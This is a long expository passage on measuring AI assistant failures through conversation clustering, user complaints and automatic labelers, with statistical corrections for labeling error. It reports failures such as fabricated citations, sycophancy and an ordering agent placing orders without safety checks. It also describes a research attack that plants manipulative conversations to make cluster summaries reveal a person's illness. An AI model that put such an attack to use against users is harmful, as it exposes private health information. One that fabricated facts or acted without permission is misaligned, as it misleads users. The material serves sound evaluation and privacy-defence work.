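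Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the classifiers had likely made mistakes in the clusters where they disagreed.

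| Cluster or type of conversation | Likely error of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Résumé and job application advice | Flagged too often |
| Programming questions related to security | Flagged too often |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Flagged too often |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| Uncensored novels with extreme content | Flagged only 60% |
| Unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes | Flagged only 31% |

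The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct. They correlated well with human ratings (0.84) on the 200 conversations people checked, but the model could still be wrong about a whole cluster.

The invented company could use the same method to compare its grader's results with its users' complaints. If the grader marks many fabrications in a cluster but few users complain, that would suggest users aren't noticing them, as Ojewale and colleagues suspected of their students.

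### Finding new failures and measuring known ones

Open clustering, the method Clio uses, can find failures that nobody thought to look for. If an assistant starts praising terrible business ideas, those conversations may form a cluster even though no category exists for them. Alternatively, a company can write one question in advance, such as "Does this reply present a nonexistent person, event, source or quotation as real?", and have a model answer it for every conversation in a sample. A fixed question can't reveal a failure nobody anticipated, but the company can calculate a rate from the answers because it knows exactly what it counted and how many conversations it checked.

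To compute a gate metric, a grader applies a fixed question to every test answer. The company can apply the same question to real replies and compare the two rates, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic, provided it allows for the grader's errors and the different mix of prompts in real use.

The size of a cluster can't be compared directly with a gate metric because it depends on the number of clusters, k, and on what else was in the sample. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a user asks for a recipe and then gets an invented court case, the conversation may count only as cooking.

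The company should use clusters to decide which questions to ask. Suppose users in one cluster keep correcting the assistant about time zones. An analyst defines the failure, and a model applies that definition to a random sample of conversations from this release and the last one. If the failure is common, the testers write prompts that provoke it and add a metric to the release gate. Anthropic similarly recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open clusters for understanding what each category contains.

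Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods at Google in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*. They sorted 2.1 million conversations about making or editing images into roughly 800 clusters, then had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. One question was whether the user had thrown away an image and started again with nearly the same prompt. Frequent restarts could be a sign of dissatisfaction among people who never file a complaint.

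A badly worded fixed question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld one entire facet from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions.

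If the company asks a question that assumes a problem, such as "What did the assistant do wrong?", the model will find something wrong in every conversation, however trivial. Anthropic advises adding an explicit option such as "nothing notable". Cluster names can also exaggerate, partly because Clio's instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harm. A conversation in which the assistant merely agreed with the user may end up in a cluster about "uncritical sycophancy".

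The sampling method also affects the rate. One of Clio's two methods draws replies at random and includes the conversations they came from, so longer conversations are more likely to be selected. If long conversations more often contain fabrications, the share of sampled conversations with a fabrication will be higher than if every conversation had an equal chance of selection.

### When only the boundary moved

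Anthropic says that two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, partly because a model may describe the same behavior in different words each time. If the company clusters equally large samples from two weeks, a category can therefore appear to grow even when the failure is no more common than before.

| Cluster | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented court cases | 300 | 420 |
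| Unreliable legal advice | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The first cluster grew by 40%, but the assistant may have behaved the same way in both weeks if 120 conversations grouped under bad legal advice in week 1 would have been grouped under invented court cases in week 2.

Changes to the sample, the summarizing model or the prompt can each shift category boundaries. If the number of clusters, k, is fixed, a surge in one kind of request can take up several cluster centers, leaving fewer to cover everything else. A new summarizing model may write "cited a nonexistent case" where the old one wrote "gave inaccurate legal information". A prompt that asks for more specific names may produce names based on a cluster's most striking members.

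The company can reduce the problem by clustering both weeks together and counting how many conversations in each cluster came from each week. It can also keep the cluster centers from week 1 and assign new conversations to them, although a new kind of failure would then end up in an old cluster. Neither method helps if the summarizing model has changed between the weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which named Clio's clusters in 2024, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly.

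The answers to fixed questions also depend on a model, so the company needs to double-code a sample whenever it replaces that model. The written definitions stay the same when the model changes, whereas a cluster's boundary is specific to the run that produced it.

### What a minimum size of 50 removes

Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. If the invented company applied that minimum to its 8,000 complaint episodes, it would drop a category containing 0.5% of them, or 40 episodes. Waiting a second week might bring the category to 80, but the company would then learn about the failure a week late. If it instead merged small clusters, as Anthropic does with some that are too small to release, the 40 episodes could be grouped with unrelated ones.

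The minimum determines how rare a failure can be in a sample of conversations and still be included. The table shows how many cases to expect at two failure rates.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Expected in 100,000 | Expected in 250,000 | Expected in 10 million | Sample needed to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 88 | 3,500 | About 143,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 400 | 1.25 million |

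A study of about 250,000 conversations, the size of the studies in Anthropic's pilot, would probably include the first failure but almost certainly miss the second.

These sample sizes are optimistic. A company that expects 50 cases will get fewer than 50 almost half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 50, it needs about 178,000 conversations for the more common failure and 1.55 million for the rarer one. The calculation also assumes that every case lands in one cluster. If the cases split evenly among three clusters, the company needs about 429,000 and 3.75 million conversations to expect 50 in each. A fixed question avoids this problem because all the cases count toward one total.

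Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies. A higher minimum is better for privacy, but a minimum of 200 cases would require four times as many conversations as a minimum of 50. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It isn't useful for finding a single dangerous answer either, which is another reason to send severe complaints straight to a person.

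### Leaks from cluster descriptions

A description of a large group can still reveal something about one of its members. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether invented secrets, such as fake email addresses, would reappear in published descriptions of grouped conversations. Mehta planted the secrets in many of 3,000 artificial conversations, clustered the conversations, and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained a planted secret, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

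Nearly every cluster exposed someone, but most individuals stayed hidden because each description quoted very little. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets (2.8%) leaked. Quoting was the riskiest way to write a description, and Clio's instructions call for a general one.

Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like an email address, phone number or similar identifier. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32. The filter's patterns matched the format of the planted secrets, which made them easier to catch. It would miss a phrase like "the only dentist in the village". Mehta tested the two protections together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

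*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more active threat, in which an attacker adds manipulative conversations to the data to make a cluster description reveal one person's illness. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and knew the system's setup, including its minimum cluster size of 50.

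With Claude models running the copy, the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known facts. With Qwen models, it succeeded in 81%. A more cautious version named a disease only when a description revealed one. It answered for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen, and those answers were right 100% and 98.4% of the time, respectively.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets when there were 1,000 conversations, 8% when there were 10,000 and 2% when there were 100,000. The answers it gave remained correct.

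Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's privacy auditor out of their main experiments and tested it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave its top privacy rating to more than half, often on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are common information. In Anthropic's evaluation, a similar auditor found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations and in none of the final descriptions. It was 98% accurate on a test set with planted private details, but those details included names and addresses, which are easier to recognize.

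Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, it published the results of an outside audit in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from released clusters. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the dates of a study in advance. It also notes that the conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large amount of traffic, fall in clusters that meet the minimum sizes, and pass automated and human review.

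Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details beforehand, and that the audit didn't test this. They seem to be right about the audit, since the team worked from finished clusters. But the fall to 2% at 100,000 conversations supports Anthropic's view that an attack on its live system would be difficult.

Complaints are more exposed than ordinary conversations because the invented company groups every complaint it receives, without the protection of random sampling, and because anyone can submit text through a feedback form. The company should keep descriptions of complaint clusters internal and have someone review them before they circulate.

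### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. The system adds random noise so that its output would be almost as likely if that record had never been in the data. For any possible result, the guarantee is:

Probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, including someone's conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely when ε is 0.04. When ε is 5, it could make a result about 148 times as likely in the worst case.

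*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds noise when choosing cluster centers, counting each cluster's members and counting keywords from a prepared list. A model then writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. Unlike Clio's protections, the guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions to leave out private details.

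To measure what was lost by adding privacy protection, the Urania paper checked how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Each total for ε in the table is the sum of the values for the system's separate parts.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
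| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Noise can also let an empty cluster pass the minimum size, and Urania then describes it with random keywords, so a published category may correspond to no conversations. Models that compared individual descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, but good descriptions don't make up for missing topics when the purpose is to find unforeseen failures.

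The differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets weaker protection. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a worst-case version of Urania. With ε at 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, 58% to 100% were right. A system can therefore offer differential privacy and still protect people poorly if ε is too large.

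Google researchers have since tried to reduce the loss of topics. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) found that Urania's quality drops rapidly under strict privacy. Their system skips embeddings, collects keywords that occur often enough to survive the noise, and has a model propose topics from those keywords. Under strict settings, its topics become broader rather than incoherent. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics may look sensible but can't reveal anything new about the data.

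Asking fixed questions loses much less accuracy. If a model answers yes or no for each conversation and the company publishes only the total, the noise added at an ε of 1 typically changes that total by one or two, whether the true count is 50 or 5,000. The company could therefore publish a differentially private fabrication rate for its 10 million conversations with almost no loss of accuracy. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system of this kind, in which a model answers questions such as whether the user is frustrated.

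The 8,000 complaint episodes are a small dataset for private clustering, and the noise it adds could easily hide rare categories. Users wrote these complaints for someone at the company to read, so a small authorized team can read them directly and use what it learns to write fixed questions about the conversations that nobody submitted.

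## How automatic labeling goes wrong

A small team could read 8,000 complaint episodes after an important release, but probably not every week, so the company still depends on its automatic labeler. In the running example, the labeler finds 80% of the complaints about made-up facts and wrongly adds 5% of the other complaints to that category. Those averages don't show which complaints it gets wrong, or whether it will make the same mistakes next month.

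### Missed cases and false alarms

A labeler can miss serious cases because it favors milder labels. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 graded 2,000 bug reports without any training on the task. Llama 3 found only 16% of the critical reports and Qwen 2.5 only 13%, although they were right 74% and 70% of the time when they labeled a report critical. Both labeled well over half of all reports minor. This may be partly because the program that parsed their replies recorded "minor" whenever a reply contained no valid label.

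False alarms do the most damage in rare categories. *GitReq* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 6,302 texts about software requirements. The model found 90% of the texts about maintainability, a rare category, but about 80% of the texts it put in that category were false alarms.

Complaints about made-up facts may also be rare. *My AI is Lying to Me*, an analysis of three million app reviews, found that 1.75% of reports about AI errors concerned hallucinations, according to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026). If the same share of the invented company's complaints were about made-up facts, more than three-quarters of the complaints its labeler put in that category would be false alarms.

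### Neighboring categories and forced labels

Some categories are so close that a labeler mixes them up. *ShopEase* (2026) describes a customer-support system that picks a category by searching for the most similar policy text. The system filed 79 refund queries under returns. The mistake is understandable because a customer who returns something usually wants a refund.

A single word can also mislead a labeler. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had language models sort employees' requests for technical help. A small Llama 3 model put 80 tickets about access under hardware, including one about a license for the program Visual Studio.

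When no category fits, a labeler may assign the record to the nearest one. The ShopEase test included 205 queries whose correct label was "Unknown". The system gave none of them that label and assigned 125 to shipping. Instructions can encourage this error. A prompt for sorting support tickets in *RAILS* (2026) requires exactly one label per ticket and includes the instruction "When in doubt, assign a topic label." That makes sense for a support team, which has to send every ticket to someone. But when measuring complaint rates, the same instruction could cause "I can't trust it anymore" to be counted as a report of a fabrication.

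The opposite mistake is to put too much into the catch-all category. In seven of Gupta's eight setups, the most frequent confusion was labeling tickets from another category as "Miscellaneous". When Gupta changed the wording of one Llama prompt and the limit on the reply's length, the model put 77.5% of 200 tickets in that category. In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), about 60% of the errors involved "Others" or "Data Services". One user wrote only that the portal's output wasn't what they expected. The message belonged under "Data Services", but nothing in its wording indicated that.

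*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends looking closely at such catch-all categories, because a labeler can overuse or underuse them if nobody has written down when they apply. The invented company's "none of these" class therefore needs its own rule. The paper also describes a way to find the source of an error. An analyst picks out the categories that the labeler confuses most, reads five to ten records that show each pattern of confusion, and compares both labels with the written rule. Sometimes the labeler was right and the human-written reference label was wrong.

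### Error rates that change between releases

If a labeler's error rates stay the same from week to week, its labels can still show whether complaints are rising or falling. Comparisons between releases suffer most when the error rates change from one release to the next, because that change can look like a change in the assistant.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 complaints before a release and 10,000 after it, and replaces its labeler when the release ships. The new labeler is better, with 90% recall and 98% specificity.

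| After the release | Real complaints about made-up facts | Complaints the labeler marks | Apparent change from 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labeler, no real change | 1,000 | 1,250 | None |
| Same labeler, 30% more real cases | 1,300 | 1,475 | Up 18% |
| Better labeler, no real change | 1,000 | 1,080 | Down 14% |
| Better labeler, 30% more real cases | 1,300 | 1,344 | Up 8% |

The old labeler understates the 30% rise but correctly shows an increase. The better labeler shows a 14% improvement that did not happen, which the company would probably attribute to the release.

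Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, gave the same 624 sentences from app reviews to two versions of ChatGPT, using four different prompts with each. People had labeled 147 of the sentences "none". Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT 4 Legacy used that label 169 to 233 times, and ChatGPT 4o used it 86 to 108 times. A company that switched from the older version to the newer one would have seen the amount of feedback labeled "none" fall by about half without any change in what users wrote.

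The company may not know that its labeler has changed. Gupta points out that the name "gpt-4o-mini" referred to whichever version of that model OpenAI was serving that day. Repeated runs of one model can also differ. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes a system at Google in which Gemini sorts survey comments, and reports that it doesn't always give the same text the same label. If those differences are random, they should mostly average out over thousands of comments, but a new model version's bias toward one category won't.

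A labeler's error rates can also change when the mix of complaints changes. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of message sorting in twelve languages, a labeler built on an English model made 125 errors, while a multilingual one made 73. If a release brings the assistant to new countries, more complaints will arrive in languages that an English-based labeler handles badly, and the labeler's overall recall and specificity will change even though nobody has modified it.

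A labeler's precision on one channel may not hold on another. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) covers a classifier of incidents involving language models, whose precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. All 323 precision checks used incidents from the security group of reports. The group on AI harms had none, so the analysis started from a neutral assumption about precision there, averaging 50%. A company that checks its labeler only on support tickets would similarly have to guess its precision on forum posts.

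A new release may change how users word their complaints. If the new assistant invents plausible footnotes where the old one invented court cases, users will describe the problem in words that didn't appear in earlier complaints. A formula can correct the rate of complaints in a category for the labeler's known errors, but only if the company measured those errors with the same labeler on similar complaints.

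### How accurate language models are on user feedback

Most of these studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 doesn't show whether a labeler wrongly marks more complaints than it misses, so a good F1 doesn't guarantee an accurate count. The invented labeler, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80, has an F1 of 0.71, and a labeler with those two numbers swapped would have the same F1. With 1,000 real cases, the first would mark 1,250 complaints and the second would mark 800.

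*From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini) on app reviews. The models sorted reviews into feature requests, bug reports and other. Average F1 across those categories ranged from 0.32, for Llama 2 without examples, to 0.74, for Llama 3 with a few examples. Adding examples alone raised Llama 2's score to 0.57.

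Sorting reviews by software quality, such as usability or reliability, was harder, with F1 scores from 0.40 to 0.55. This task is closer to the invented company's, because users rarely name the quality they are unhappy with.

Groen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT did worse with detailed categories than with simple ones. They first asked it to separate useless reviews from ones that could help a developer. With one prompt, ChatGPT 4 Legacy found only 26% of the useless reviews, though 92% of those it labeled useless were. The best setup, with ChatGPT 4o, found 88% of the useless reviews, and 80% of those it labeled useless were. When the models had to choose among seven detailed categories, accuracy fell to between 58% and 64%, and ChatGPT 4o did not do significantly better than ChatGPT 4 Legacy.

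The errors on the detailed task favored some categories over others.

| Category | Labels assigned by people | Labels assigned by ChatGPT, across eight setups |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 117 | 132 to 164 |
| Feature request | 79 | 91 to 126 |
| User-friendliness | 153 | 40 to 116 |
| Security | 28 | 10 to 17 |

According to the people's labels, users mentioned user-friendliness more than stability. Every ChatGPT setup reversed that order.

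Results from 2026 with newer models are mixed. Gupta's best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted 47.7% of 1,000 tickets correctly, while DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model trained on 33,486 labeled tickets, got 87.9% right. The comparison favored DistilBERT because Haiku received eight category names and 24 examples but no definitions, and the meaning of a name like "Internal Project" depends on the organization. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) extended the five-model study with the much stronger GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but used them only to link related software documents, so the feedback scores still come from the small models.

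GPT-5.2, the strongest model in these text-sorting tests, raised false alarms on maintainability. OpenAI has since released several better models, and today's best models would probably score higher, especially with good definitions. But they still can't recover information the user left out. For example, Groen and colleagues note that "app doesn't work" could refer to a problem with installation, reliability, compatibility or security, or could come from a user who hasn't understood the app. Maddock and colleagues say the only reliable way they know to measure such a system is to compare its labels with ones people have assigned by hand, which takes up some of the time the system was meant to save.

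### Order failures filed under "brand voice"

A labeler can detect a problem but have no category that fits it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions, and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. All three researchers work for Lumivate, the company behind the agent.

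A program generated test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, each with five to nine customer messages in English or Mandarin. A language model then graded each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could also note a suspected bug. People read the transcripts to see what the automatic checks had missed.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the checks had caught none. Both samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 6% to 55% in the first batch and 0% to 14% in the second.

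The grader's notes suggest that it noticed more bugs than these results imply. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. A keyword search classified 114 of them as describing defects in order confirmation or in the agent's record of the cart. The grader had scored 113 of those under "brand voice".

In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy before placing the order. The grader had no category for safety or for confirmation rules, so it put this type of conversation under brand voice, and a manager who saw only the totals would have tried to fix the agent's tone.

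That is a labeling fault, and adding the missing categories should fix much of it. The score of 0 out of 23 has a separate cause, which is that the gate that passed or failed each conversation did not use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the test program. Better categories alone would have left the result at zero, so it doesn't measure how many defects the grader could recognize. The result of 2 out of 9 is harder to interpret, because the paper credits those detections to the grader in one place and to the gate in another.

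The percentages may not apply to other products, or even to this agent's real customers. The test program deliberately favored difficult situations that develop over several messages, where the checks were weakest. The human review was also incomplete. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

The routing problem generalizes more easily. If the invented company's scheme has a category for tone but none for acting without permission, complaints about unauthorized purchases could easily end up under tone as well.

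### Problems that users can see and graders can't

Some failures are hard to recognize without the user's help. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in two ways in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. First, they planted errors by having a model damage each answer to 500 difficult prompts in four ways, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. Second, they used a model to find places in public chatbot conversations where users had objected to an answer.

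Much of the real feedback reflected personal preferences. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and only afterward say that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the first recipe wrong. A model classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the researchers kept only that feedback. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications they checked. A complaint labeler also has to set aside complaints that only reflect a user's preferences.

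The researchers then had two models revise each answer, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The important cases are those where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem.

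| Data | Model that revised the answers | Cases | Grader preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

In 63% of the cases in the 34% row, the grader chose the answer that still had the problem, and it called the rest ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since revisions made without feedback more often changed the tone or formatting.

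The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look because they depend on Gemini's earlier decisions about which answers were fixed. When people checked a sample of those decisions, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. If many of the "fixed" answers weren't fixed, some of the grader's apparent mistakes were reasonable choices. The planted errors are better evidence, and they support the milder conclusion that the grader often missed a real correction, particularly when a model nearly as capable as the grader had needed help to make it.

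### Shared blind spots

The company's labeler and grader can agree even when both are missing cases. Suppose both examine the same flagged conversations, 100 of which contain a fabrication, and each finds 80. If their mistakes are independent, they will both find about 64, and each will find about 16 that the other missed. The company can tell from those disagreements that it is missing cases. If both run on similar models and overlook the same 20, they will agree perfectly, and comparing them won't reveal the missed cases.

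Some evidence suggests that models make the same mistakes. In the study by Groen and colleagues, all eight ChatGPT setups agreed on the label for 269 sentences, and 39 of those labels (14%) were wrong. Unanimous labels were more accurate than the rest, so agreement is some evidence that a label is correct. But the eight setups used only two related models, so their labels are far from independent.

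Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model has trouble judging problems it can't solve. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare the smaller model's revisions of answers that contained planted errors. It chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could also fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Some of that gap may exist because the second group was harder for any grader. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose the corrected answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same cases. Using a different, stronger model therefore helps, but this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the model's greater strength.

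None of these experiments paired a complaint labeler with a release-test grader, so the size of the overlap in practice is unknown. There is good reason to expect less overlap, because a complaint gives the labeler information that the grader never had. For example, a grader may accept a confident citation of a court case, while the labeler only has to understand the user's statement that "I looked this case up and it doesn't exist".

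On a subset of the planted errors, telling a model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of fixed answers by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B. In the main experiment, feedback that explained the correction raised it by about 9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 32 for Qwen3-8B.

This advantage disappears if the user didn't notice the fabrication, since there will be no complaint about it. It also shrinks when the complaint is vague, and a labeler that relies on a mistaken complaint will repeat the user's error. The company should have people with access to outside sources check some of the conversations that both systems passed, because comparing the two systems can't reveal a fabrication that both missed.

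## Correcting a complaint rate for labeling errors

The company can correct a complaint rate if it knows how often its labeler misses complaints that belong in the category and how often it marks complaints that don't. From these two error rates and the share of complaints the labeler marked, it can work out the share that belong in the category, without finding the individual mistakes.

Suppose the company replaces its first labeler with a better one that applies the gate's definition of a fabricated fact, so wrong opening hours no longer count. The new labeler has 85% recall and 97% specificity. The company runs it on the first week's 8,000 episodes, of which only 160 (2%) truly concern fabricated facts.

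### From the labeled share to the true share

The labeler finds 85% of the 160 real cases, which is 136. It also wrongly marks 3% of the other 7,840 episodes, which is about 235. Together that makes 371 episodes, or 4.64% of the total, more than twice the true share. The general relation is:

Labeled share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The company sees only the 4.64%, so it has to solve this equation for the true share:

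True share = (labeled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the 3% that the labeler would mark even if no episode were real. The denominator is the labeler's chance of marking a real case (85%) minus its chance of marking an unrelated one (3%). In the example, the result is 0.0164 ÷ 0.82, or 2%.

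The correction lowers the complaint rate from 3.7 to 1.6 episodes per 100,000 conversations. It doesn't identify which of the 371 marks are wrong. It also doesn't adjust for how likely users are to complain, because it covers only the complaints they sent.

### Why one point of specificity matters so much

The company will never know its labeler's recall and specificity exactly. The table shows how the corrected share changes if the company assumes slightly different values, with the labeled share fixed at 4.64%.

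| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected share | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | Below zero | None |
| 85% | 96% | 0.8% | 63 |
| 85% | 97% | 2.0% | 160 |
| 85% | 98% | 3.2% | 254 |
| 80% | 97% | 2.1% | 170 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.9% | 151 |

With 7,840 unrelated episodes and only 160 real cases, each point of specificity lost adds about 78 false alarms, while each point of recall lost adds fewer than two missed cases. An error of one point in specificity therefore changes the corrected share by more than half of the true share, but an error of five points in recall changes it very little.

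The problem gets worse as the category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this when it estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest normally reports the labeler's uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between the labeler and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. The invented company is far past the first threshold, since its false-alarm rate of 3% is almost two-thirds of its measured share of 4.64%.

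If the labeler marks nothing one week, the formula gives −0.03 ÷ 0.82, or −3.7%. A share can't be negative, so the company would report zero. But it should also check the labeler, because one with 97% specificity should mark about 240 of 8,000 episodes by mistake even if there are no real cases. Either the labeler has stopped working or the specificity figure is out of date. When averaging several weeks, the company should keep any negative results, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

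### Several categories at once

When a labeler picks one category from a list, the company also needs a confusion matrix, which shows how often episodes in each category are mislabeled as each of the others. Suppose 1,000 episodes each concern either a refusal or an ignored instruction.

| | Truly a refusal | Truly an ignored instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as a refusal | 90% | 20% |
| Labeled as an ignored instruction | 10% | 80% |

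The labeler reports 410 refusals and 590 ignored instructions, which gives two equations:

0.9 × refusals + 0.2 × ignored instructions = 410

0.1 × refusals + 0.8 × ignored instructions = 590

The solution is 300 refusals and 700 ignored instructions. The labeler overstated refusals by more than a third because it labeled 140 ignored instructions as refusals and mislabeled only 30 refusals.

A longer list works the same way, with one equation per category:

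Labeled shares = confusion matrix × true shares

A program solves the equations by inverting the matrix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula for a single yes-or-no question.

The amount of checking grows quickly with the number of categories, since a scheme with 10 categories has 90 separate error rates. The correction also magnifies errors when the labeler can barely tell two categories apart. If it labeled 60% of true refusals and 50% of true ignored instructions as refusals, an error of one percentage point in the labeled share of refusals would move the corrected share by 10 points. The company would do better to merge two such categories.

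The matrix also works only if each episode has exactly one label. If an episode can have several, the company should correct each category's rate separately, treating the category as a yes-or-no question.

### Estimating shares from the words in the complaints

Another option is to estimate the share of texts in each category directly, without labeling each text, as Hopkins and King (2010) do in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. They developed this method because a classifier can be right about most individual texts and still get the shares badly wrong. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev) gives the extreme example of a rule that war never occurs, which is right about more than 99% of pairs of countries in a given year but useless for estimating how common war is.

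In the original method, people first label a sample of texts. A program picks about 16 word stems at random and records which of them each text contains. It calculates how common each combination of stems is in each category of the labeled sample and in the unlabeled texts as a whole. Then it finds the category shares that best reproduce the frequencies in the unlabeled texts. The program repeats this with other sets of stems and averages the results.

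In a simplified version that uses one word, suppose "nonexistent" appears in 40% of the labeled complaints about fabricated facts, 1% of the other labeled complaints, and 1.78% of the new episodes. This is consistent with 2% of the new episodes being about fabricated facts, because 40% of 2% plus 1% of 98% is 1.78%. The word acts like a labeler with 40% recall and 99% specificity, and the full method combines many such weak signals.

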